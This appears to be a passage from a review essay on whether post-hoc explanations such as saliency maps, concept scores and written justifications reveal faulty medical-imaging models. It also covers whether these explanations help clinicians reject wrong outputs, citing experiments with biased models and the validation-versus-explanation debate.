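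Shortcuts of this kind occur outside the laboratory. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip fracture network that relied on the type of scanner. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast separated the patients with and without COVID-19 in COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays. The researchers found this by checking whether networks that each detect one kind of shortcut could tell the two groups apart. Three collections put together by medical professionals had no such shortcuts. The test can find a shortcut that no heat map would show, and it can do so before anyone has trained a diagnostic network, but someone still has to choose which shortcuts to look for.

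### Normal clinical concepts in a faulty network

The concept scores detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name. They were also less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps, because a sound network's scores didn't suggest that it used the tag.

The researchers then compared the scores for the clinical concepts alone, which were the finger joints, wrist and forearm bones that a radiologist examines to judge a child's bone age. A statistical test found no significant difference between the faulty and sound networks. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but it is a problem for developers who offer clinical concepts as grounds for trust, because the scores for bones and joints didn't reveal that the faulty network switched most of its answers when someone added a tag.

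Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that picks out concepts automatically, which might remove the need for a person to name the tag. The method cuts images into segments and treats each one as a candidate concept. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images they tested, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

Ranking the training images could reveal the fault only if the user chose an X-ray with a tag and noticed that more of the faulty network's top-ranked images had tags too. A common measure of quality for such rankings, the share of top images from the correct class, improved when the network was faulty. A developer who relied on this measure could have felt more confident in the worse network.

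These results fit the COVID-19 case fairly well. The side markers were visible on the X-rays that the researchers examined, and the researchers already expected the sources to differ.

### What 200 users decided

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. They were not clinicians judging X-rays. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. The table gives the median answers:

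| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The paper concludes that none of the explanations worked without a warning, because users didn't clearly reject the faulty network. With a warning, only users who saw concept scores rejected it.

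This reading seems a little harsh. Without a warning, users gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 if they saw any of the three types of explanation and 4 if they saw none. The paper marks all three differences as statistically significant. Users who saw saliency maps or concept scores also rated the faulty network lower than the sound one. A drop from "probably" to "not sure" might well lead a hospital committee to ask for more tests.

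But the differences are small. The training images lowered ratings of the sound network just as much, so they may only have made people more cautious in general. Warned users who saw no explanation gave the faulty network a higher median rating than the sound one. They saw only the network's predictions, so this is probably noise, and a one-point difference elsewhere in the table could be partly noise too.

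### Differences that people can't see

The paper's conclusion about unknown faults is open to a similar objection. On clean X-rays, the gradient maps from the faulty and sound bone-age networks had a similarity of 0.37, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. Learning the tag may therefore have changed the maps even for X-rays without one. But two sound networks that start from different random weights may also produce different maps, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar those maps would be.

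Even if the shortcut did cause the difference, that wouldn't help a hospital much, because it has only one network's maps and no sound version of the network to compare them with.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations do contain information about unknown shortcuts, even if people can't see it. They trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without it on pictures of simple shapes. Using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, they trained a classifier to tell whether the network behind an explanation was faulty, then tested it on explanations from the other 60 networks. The Explainer Divergence Score is the share of these that it classifies correctly, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

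The classifier was right at least 98 per cent of the time from heat maps alone for pictures of three-dimensional shapes, whether the shortcut was a small square, a stripe or noise across the whole picture. It was about as accurate when the picture contained no shortcut and belonged to a class unrelated to the shortcut, although these maps showed no obvious sign of a fault to the human eye. For flat shapes, its accuracy from heat maps was between 72 and 83 per cent. Its accuracy from concept-based explanations was lower, at 57 to 74 per cent across both sets of pictures.

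Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the earlier similarity scores can be misleading. Heat maps they made from pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known faults, on which a perfect explanation scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found similarities close to 0 between random images, so the score seems to depend heavily on the pictures or on how the software prepares them.

The reply shows that explanations can contain information about a shortcut. But the classifier learned from 140 networks whose faults were already known, and those networks had the same shortcut as the ones it was tested on. A hospital that could build 70 networks with a particular fault would already know what the fault was. It could add the shortcut to some X-rays and see whether the output changed, as Adebayo and colleagues did to identify their faulty networks. A more relevant test would train the classifier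 on several kinds of shortcut and test it on a new kind, preferably with medical images.

### Maps that survive random weights

Before asking whether a saliency map can reveal a fault, we should check that the map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this by making a map with the trained network, then replacing the last layer's weights with random numbers and making the map again. They then randomized the remaining layers too, one at a time from last to first, until the network had lost everything it learned. If the map still looks the same at that point, it can't have been showing what the network learned.

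When the researchers randomised the network's layers, gradient maps changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which weights the last feature maps by how much they affect the score. Maps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM, did not change, however many layers the researchers randomised. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one, the outline of a bird remained visible long after the network could no longer recognise birds. The map's positive and negative values had become scrambled, but a person looking at it could easily have missed this.

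The researchers compared the unchanged maps to the output of an edge detector, a basic image filter that involves no training. Such a filter would trace the ribs and heart on any chest X-ray, and the result might look reasonable to a doctor.

In the table of planted faults, Guided Backprop was the best method at highlighting a tag that the network used, but its maps of the faulty and sound networks were also the most alike. Edge tracing may explain both results. A tag has sharp, bright edges, so a method that traces edges will highlight it whether or not the network relies on it.

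*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the check's result depends on the task. It used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object, and its maps from trained networks clearly differed from those from a random one. So failing the check on one set of images doesn't prove that a method is useless on another.

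Passing the check also proves little. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran it on two chest X-ray networks. One had the same design as CheXNet, and the other was a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. Randomising the last layer was enough to make the Grad-CAM maps almost unrelated to the originals, so both networks passed. But a map can depend on the weights and still show the evidence for an output in the wrong place.

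### How often saliency maps find the disease

Another check is to compare the map with where radiologists see the disease. Chapagai and colleagues trained their networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi. Radiologists had outlined 520 findings in the Stanford X-rays, and a map scored a hit if its hottest point fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM scored 57.5 per cent for the older network design and 38.1 per cent for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, scored 88.8 per cent.

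Results varied widely around the average. For the older design, the maps found 96.4 per cent of enlarged hearts, which are big and always in much the same place, at the original hospital. In Hanoi, they found only 5.3 per cent of cases of pleural thickening, in which the lining around the lungs thickens. The maps did better, at 68.7 per cent, for findings at Stanford that this network had itself reported.

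Larger networks don't seem to solve the problem. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks with between 7 million and 303 million weights, using five saliency methods on two collections of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs. In most comparisons, the maps from larger networks matched the marked areas no better than those from smaller ones. Starting training from weights learned on other images made the maps depend more on what the network had learned, but didn't consistently make them more accurate.

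Some of the networks performed well even though their maps had almost no overlap with the marked areas. This could mean that the network used a shortcut, or that it used the disease and the map was wrong. The marked areas can also be so small that a slightly misplaced map would miss them. In the X-rays of collapsed lungs, they covered 1.4 per cent of the image on average. Researchers can't tell from a misplaced map whether the network used a shortcut, so they have to change the image or the network to find out.

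A heat map that highlights the right area is also weak evidence that a result is correct. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps could identify their networks' false positives, which made up between 47 and 66 per cent of positive results. For each result, they divided the share of the map's heat that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. If 60 per cent of the heat fell on a chest covering 40 per cent of the image, the ratio would be 1.5. If false positives came from tags and borders, they should have lower ratios than correct results.

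For the older design, typical values were about 1.6 for both correct and false results. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.48 at the original hospital and 0.49 at Stanford, which is no better than guessing, and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's score was more useful. In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of its positive results were false. Keeping only the half with scores furthest above the threshold reduced this to 42.1 per cent. Keeping the half whose maps were most concentrated on the chest reduced it only to 50.3 per cent, and at the original hospital this rule slightly increased the share of false results.

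Combining the map with the score didn't help. At the original hospital, results with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be false after accounting for the score, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be correct. A rule learned at the original hospital therefore made errors harder to spot in Hanoi.

Part of the reason is how these maps are calculated. Chapagai and colleagues point out that in a network like CheXNet, the map is a rearrangement of the score, so it isn't independent evidence about the decision. A doctor who is reassured by both a high score and warm colors on the map is counting the same numbers twice, although the map does show where the score came from.

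Checking whether a heat map highlights the chest is a crude measure, since the highlighted area can still be in the wrong lung. A radiologist might notice that error, which the measure can't detect. But many false results evidently come with maps that look anatomically reasonable, and a doctor who checks only whether the map highlights the chest would accept nearly all of them.

### Written reasons

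Newer models that answer questions about medical images can also write justifications for their answers, which Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call self-explanation in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. A model trained on radiology reports can write "opacity at the left base" because such phrases usually follow a diagnosis of pneumonia, even if it did not use that part of the image to reach the diagnosis. Its explanation may therefore be no more trustworthy than one written by a second model.

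Researchers can test a written reason the same way they test a heat map. If the model's stated reason for diagnosing pneumonia is an opacity, a researcher can remove the opacity from the image and run the model again. If the diagnosis stays the same, the opacity wasn't necessary for it. She can also add a hospital tag that changes the diagnosis and check whether the new reason mentions the tag.

Sadanandan and Behzadan's experiments on MedGemma suggest that such tests are needed. The larger version usually gave the same answer without the X-ray. When a model does that, a reason that cites an opacity on the X-ray is unlikely to be the real one. Formal wording in a question could change the smaller version's answer, and a doctor wouldn't expect a justification to mention that. The experiments measured the answers, so they don't show how often the model's written reasons would have failed to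 reveal what influenced its answers.

Afroogh and colleagues argue more generally that a completely faithful explanation would be an understandable version of the model, which would make post-hoc explanation unnecessary. They conclude that any post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful. That conclusion is too strong if it applies to every claim an explanation makes. DeGrave and colleagues' maps did not come close to fully explaining the COVID-19 networks, but they suggested that the side markers mattered, and swapping the markers confirmed it. Afroogh and colleagues also accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, where a developer can follow up a suspicious map with an experiment before any patient depends on the model's output.

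## Do explanations help clinicians notice wrong outputs?

A doctor usually has only a few minutes to judge one output for one patient, so she can't investigate a suspicious heat map as a developer can. An explanation can protect that patient from a wrong output only if it changes what the doctor does.

Researchers have tested explanations on clinicians in many studies, but often to see whether explanations made clinicians trust a model more, or made them more accurate when the model was right. Fewer studies compared how often clinicians repeated a model's mistake with and without an explanation. Some researchers call a reduction in those mistakes "rescue".

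Explanations can make a doctor more accurate overall but less likely to catch the model's errors. Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 80 of the 90 right outputs and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. She is right about 84 patients, including the 4 whose wrong outputs she rejected. If persuasive explanations lead her to accept every output, she will be right about 90 patients but will catch none of the model's errors.

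That may be worthwhile at this hospital. At another, the model might be right about only 60 patients in 100. The doctor would be right about 69 patients if she accepted right and wrong outputs at her old rates, but only 60 if she accepted every output. A study can't show that explanations safeguard against wrong outputs unless it includes wrong outputs and reports those results separately.

### Ratings and behaviour

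*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 doctors and medical students, and 88 per cent agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies and found that most research measures understanding, trust and performance.

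Much of this research is weak. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heat maps highly for trust and understandability. We can't tell from these ratings whether the clinicians would have rejected a wrong output.

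Clinicians' reports of how explanations affect them may not match the actual effects. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each prescribe for 16 written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each case, the doctors chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Some cases came with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with a model's suggested dose, and some with a model's suggested dose and a list of the measurements that most influenced it.

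The model's suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed for the same patients without advice. With an explanation, the shift was 85 millilitres an hour. The shift in vasopressor dose was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained suggestions than doctors who didn't, which casts doubt on questionnaires as a way to judge explanations. Because sepsis treatment has no agreed correct dose, the study measured influence rather than accuracy.

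Distrusting an output doesn't guarantee that clinicians will reject it either. In the 2026 pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, reported less trust on average in wrong recommendations than in right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones.

### When the advice is right

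In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 222 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was always correct. For some X-rays, a mark on the image showed where the problem was. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI system or a radiologist.

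The researchers could analyse six of the eight cases. The marks improved the performance of doctors in internal and emergency medicine by 5.66 per cent, a statistically significant gain. Radiologists improved by 3.41 per cent, which could be due to chance. With the marks, the non-radiologists did about as well as the radiologists.

The gains for radiologists and non-specialists are fairly close, and the main statistical model didn't include a test of whether they differed, so the results don't show that explanations help only non-specialists. On the hardest case, the marks seemed to help radiologists considerably too.

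Because the advice was always right, each mark gave the doctor more correct information and could help her see a patch of pneumonia she had overlooked. A mark that accompanied a wrong diagnosis might just as easily have drawn her attention to a harmless shadow. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also tested only correct advice, and it acknowledged that wrong advice could impair clinicians' performance.

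Studies that report only an average across all cases are also not very informative about whether explanations help clinicians notice wrong outputs. In one that the 2026 imaging review rated highly, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time working alone, 87.7 per cent with the model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a saliency map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant, and the averages don't show whether the map helped when the prediction was wrong.

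### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Clinicians' overreliance on AI is a substantial problem for explanations to address. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

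| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong, although they did better than the less experienced ones.

Other studies had similar results. Nagendran and colleagues cite research in which only 10 per cent of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians using a decision-support tool were right 62.5 per cent of the time when it suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 per cent when it didn't. Some of that gap could exist because the patients the tool misjudged were also harder for clinicians to diagnose.

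Overreliance isn't universal, though. The pilot study of mostly nurses contrasts its results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice and relied little on AI overall. Of the 57 studies covered by *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, 10 described overreliance or related biases. Two of the 57 found that clinicians relied on AI about as much as before when researchers added explanations or fitted the tool into their workflow.

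### When a model mistook old age for pneumonia

The largest direct test of whether explanations help clinicians notice wrong outputs is a randomised trial. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 American states. They each saw up to nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

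Two cases came without a model's output, to measure how well the clinicians did alone. Six cases came with an output, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each output and 231 to see only the output.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. For one patient who didn't have pneumonia, the heat map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine on the X-ray, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

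Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Model | Output alone | Output with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models worsened clinicians' performance far more than the sound model improved it. Heat maps reduced this harm by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, which ranges from making the harm about a quarter worse to undoing nearly two thirds of it. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit from heat maps. But clinicians who saw them with a biased model still did clearly worse than they had with no model, so the maps were not an adequate safeguard.

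The trial also provides little evidence that heat maps make overreliance worse. Clinicians who saw them did slightly better with both kinds of model.

The failure is surprising because these maps worked as defenders of explanations hope. A map that highlighted the bones was fairly faithful to the model and showed a rather implausible basis for diagnosing pneumonia, so it should have made a doctor suspicious.

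The maps may have failed to help for several reasons, which the trial can't separate. Some clinicians may have ignored them. Others may have thought the colours pointed roughly to the chest, since the ribs lie across the lungs on a frontal X-ray. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. It is easy to recognise that bone is irrelevant to pneumonia, but the clinician must also realise that colour over bone means the output may be worthless.

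The study's design could have made a biased model's errors look easier or harder to catch than they are in practice. The clinicians read written cases, so they couldn't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and nobody would come to harm if they were careless. They also saw only three outputs from biased models. In the COVID-19 work, Janizek warned that shortcuts become obvious only across many X-rays, so three may be too few to reveal a pattern. On the other hand, half of the outputs came from biased models. A hospital product should fail much less often, and a doctor who has seen it succeed a hundred times may be less alert to the next failure.

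### Boxes and comparison images

The form of an explanation may affect how readily doctors accept it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites a chest X-ray experiment in which doctors did better with explanations that marked features on the image than with explanations that compared it to a typical example. The doctors seemed largely unaware of the effect.

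That experiment involved 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists. Each read eight X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was right for six and wrong for two. Half the design used boxes drawn around the abnormality, and the other half used a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

When the AI's advice was right, doctors who saw boxes were correct 92.8 per cent of the time, against 85.3 per cent for those who saw comparison images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent. The second difference is small and could easily be chance, but each doctor saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.

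Boxes also led doctors to agree with the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right. The boxes seem to have worked partly by making doctors check less. That saves time and improves accuracy when the advice is good, but a safeguard should make doctors check more.

The benefit of boxes depended on expertise. Non-radiologists gained from them only when the system's stated confidence was high, and radiologists only when it was lower. Perhaps radiologists had little need for a box in the high-confidence cases, though the experiment didn't test this.

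The study's design limits what it can show about whether explanations help clinicians notice wrong advice. No group received advice without an explanation, so we can't tell whether either kind was better or worse than none. Radiologists also prepared the boxes by hand to imitate a good system, but Chapagai and colleagues found that heat maps from real networks are often much less accurate.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

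In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to record what 19 intensive-care doctors looked at while making decisions in a simulated ward, which written cases can't show. The doctors examined a mannequin and a patient chart, and a researcher playing a nurse asked them to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then displayed a recommended dose, either safe or unsafe, and the doctors could change their prescriptions.

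The screen also showed four explanations at once. One listed the most important measurements, and another showed similar training cases. The third estimated the patient's risk of death, and the fourth estimated how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives. The model and its recommendations were fictional, but the explanations were modeled on types that real systems use.

The doctors looked at the screen more often when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra looks were at the recommendation. The doctors looked at the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance.

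The simplest reading is that the doctors recognised a strange dose from their own knowledge and didn't turn to the explanations to find out why. But as the researchers acknowledge, 19 doctors are too few to rule out a difference in how much they looked at the explanations. A doctor might also learn all she needs from one glance.

The doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the recommended dose by an average of 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute when the recommendation was safe and 0.30 when it was unsafe, so they evidently didn't adopt the unsafe doses. Their fluid doses, however, were about as close to the recommendation when it was unsafe as when it was safe. All the doctors saw the explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped when doctors did resist unsafe recommendations.

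According to Nagendran and colleagues, a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs found that explanations did not stop clinicians from being misled by deliberately poor recommendations.

### Scrambled reasons and false diagnoses

Two studies from 2026 changed the explanation or the diagnosis to see how clinicians would respond. The first, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues), tested a model that suggests insulin doses for hospital patients. The model's explanation lists the ten factors, or combinations of factors, that most raised or lowered the suggested dose.

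Eight clinicians prescribed insulin for 40 patients, first without help, then with an AI model's suggested dose, and finally with both the suggestion and an explanation. The stages were at least a week apart. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses. The clinicians' average error fell from 1.14 units without help to 1.01 with the suggestion, and to 0.89 when the explanation was added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence rose from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

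For ten cases, the researchers scrambled the explanations by randomly reassigning how much each factor had contributed. They left the suggested doses unchanged and didn't tell the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for the four junior clinicians.

The clinicians were therefore paying attention to the content of the explanations, which the trial of heat maps couldn't establish. But the experiment tested a bad explanation of an unaltered dose, so it can't show whether a good explanation would help clinicians notice a bad dose. The "benefit" score also combined accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who sensibly became less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation would score lower.

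Another problem is that He and colleagues had specialists review early versions of their normal explanations, and engineers then added rules until the explanations agreed with medical common sense. For example, one patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had then risen. The original explanation indicated that this combination lowered the model's next suggested dose. The researchers considered that wrong and added a rule, after which the explanation indicated that the combination raised the dose.

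The rules changed the explanation but not the model. If the original explanation was faithful, the model had responded to the high blood sugar in the wrong direction, and the new explanation hid this fault from the doctors. If explanations are always made to agree with medical knowledge, clinicians can't use them to notice when a model contradicts it.

Wagner and Schlippe tested false diagnoses by showing 33 participants chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation, including heat maps, boxes, written reports, a chatbot and combinations of these. Each kind came with one correct diagnosis and one false one. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across all eight kinds. Participants made the most false diagnoses with heat maps. A box with a written report had the best ratings, but 32 per cent of participants' diagnoses with it were still false and 20 per cent were partly false.

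The ranking of methods is uncertain because each method had only one false diagnosis, so one difficult X-ray could make a method look bad. About 15 per cent of the participants were students, and few had experience with AI in diagnosis.

In one of the sample explanations, a diagnosis of atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) came with a report describing a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and otherwise clear lungs. An error like this might be easy to catch, because a doctor could spot the contradiction just by reading the report. She would learn that something was wrong, but nothing about how the model reached its diagnosis.

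### Why an average can mislead

Experience seems to matter in several of these studies. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones from He and colleagues' good explanations and lost more from the scrambled ones. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow wrong advice about mammograms. This makes sense, because less experienced doctors have less knowledge to check an explanation against. The pattern is tentative, though, since the insulin study included only four junior and four senior clinicians.

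Experience doesn't always predict who benefits. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Each examined 65 images alone, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The model compares parts of each image with parts of its training images, and the explanation shows these comparisons. The explanation is therefore part of the model's design, unlike most explanations that other researchers tested.

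The clinicians' average error in estimating age fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate. It fell slightly further, to 14.3 days, when they also saw the explanation, but this further drop could be due to chance. The model alone had an error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimate. They don't normally estimate age by eye in this way, which may have made them more willing to defer to the model.

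Participants varied widely around the averages. One agreed with the model 49 per cent of the time without explanations and 98 per cent with them, while another's agreement fell from 97 per cent to 69 per cent. Two agreed with the model every time, both with and without explanations. Some participants became more accurate with explanations and others became less accurate.

None of the characteristics the researchers recorded in advance, including age, clinical experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would improve. However, participants who afterwards judged the explanations helpful tended to have reduced their errors. This conflicts with the dosing study, where ratings and behaviour were unrelated, but with only ten participants, a few unusual people could produce such a result.

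Nicolson and colleagues also used a measure of reliance that would be useful in other studies. They counted reliance as appropriate when a clinician relied on a model that was closer to the truth than her own estimate, or didn't rely on one that was further away. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old and a sonographer estimates 180. If the model estimates 195, she should rely on it, and ignoring it would be under-reliance. If the model estimates 240, relying on it would be overreliance.

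By this measure, clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 65.8 per cent of estimates without explanations and 69.2 per cent with them, a difference that was not significant. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as overreliance. Because the clinicians more often erred by ignoring a model that was better than they were, a safeguard that only made them more sceptical could have made their estimates worse.

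### Studies in which explanations seemed to help

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) tested a tool that helps clinicians decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Twenty-three health professionals judged five invented patients with only the tool's score and recommendation, then five more with an explanation as well. The explanation showed which factors had raised or lowered the score and where the patient stood among earlier patients, including some the tool had misjudged.

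Each set included one patient whom the tool would wrongly send home. The tool assesses only the severity of COVID-19, and both patients needed admission because of complications or risks from recent chemotherapy. In principle, a doctor who reads the explanation's list of factors might notice that the patient's most urgent problem isn't on it.

The researchers report that explanations reduced automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without looking for evidence against it. But they also report that participants showed more confirmation bias, favouring evidence for what they already believed, and that explanations did little to help them understand the tool's limitations. Something other than the explanations may have reduced automation bias, because everyone saw the same patients in the same order, with explanations always in the second half. Participants might have grown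 more careful with practice, or the second patient's need for admission might have been easier to recognise.

Kraft and colleagues offer a better case for explanations. They studied eight professionals who review overnight recordings to count arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in the brain's electrical activity. Each reviewed about twelve hours of recordings. The researchers had set the model to miss as few arousals as possible, which meant more false alarms, so part of the professionals' job was to reject wrong outputs.

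The participants worked without help, with the model's markings alone, or with a transparent version of the model. The transparent version showed which signals had contributed to each marking, how confident the model was, and the confidence threshold for marking an arousal. In some sessions the participants had help from the start, and in others they scored the recording themselves and then used the model to check their work. When used as a check, the transparent version improved their median performance at identifying individual arousals by about 30 per cent compared with the markings alone.

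This is a large effect in professionals doing their ordinary work. But it doesn't show how much they gained from noticing wrong outputs, because part of the improvement could have come from finding arousals they had missed. One of the two standards for correct answers was also the clinical standard used to train the model, so agreeing with the model would raise a participant's score. The sample was again small, with eight participants.

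This study differed from the trial with biased pneumonia models in several ways. Participants formed their own opinion before they saw the model's. They judged many markings in each recording, so they had time to learn what kinds of mistakes the model made. The explanation pointed to signals they were trained to read and could re-examine. It also included the model's confidence, which might have helped on its own. The study wasn't designed to show which of these differences mattered.

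Some independent evidence supports the importance of forming an opinion first. Kraft and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found in 2021 that people often followed wrong AI suggestions unless the software made them stop and think. In the sleep study, however, both the transparent version and the later check slowed scoring, and most participants preferred to have the model's help from the start.

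## Must a doctor understand why a model is right before relying on it?

Experiments with clinicians can show whether explanations improve decisions, but not whether a doctor needs an explanation before relying on a model. A doctor who relies on a model she can't understand may be acting as reasonably as one who prescribes a drug without knowing how it works. Or she may be failing her patient even when the output is right, because she can't say why it is right.

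Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes two opposing views on when a doctor may use the output of a "black-box" model, whose workings are too complex for people to follow. The Validation View is that she may use it if the model has met the standards of safety and reliability that medicine sets for drugs and devices. The Explanation View is that she may use it only if she has a post-hoc explanation of why the model produced it. Other critics dislike both options. They doubt that post-hoc explanations provide any understanding, and some would prefer models that people can understand without such explanations.

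### Tested reliability is enough

The philosopher Alex John London defended an influential version of the Validation View in 2019. *“Just” accuracy?* summarises his view fairly and calls it compelling, though it argues that some medical decisions do require explanations. London points out that gaps in medical knowledge often leave doctors unable to explain why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still can't fully explain why lithium steadies mood.

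Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. London concludes that careful testing is often a better guide than an explanation of why something should work. If so, choosing a less accurate model because doctors can follow its reasoning will harm some patients for little benefit.

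*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) explains why reliability could justify a belief, using the example of dose-AI, an imagined black-box system that calculates chemotherapy doses. In this example, medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from comparing the system's results with known answers and experimental data, checking that they don't depend on quirks of the model, reviewing the system's record in use, and asking experts to judge it.

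Their formal definition requires only that a reliable system's next results be more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. A system could meet that standard and still be wrong far too often to set chemotherapy doses, so the hospital would have to decide how much reliability it needs.

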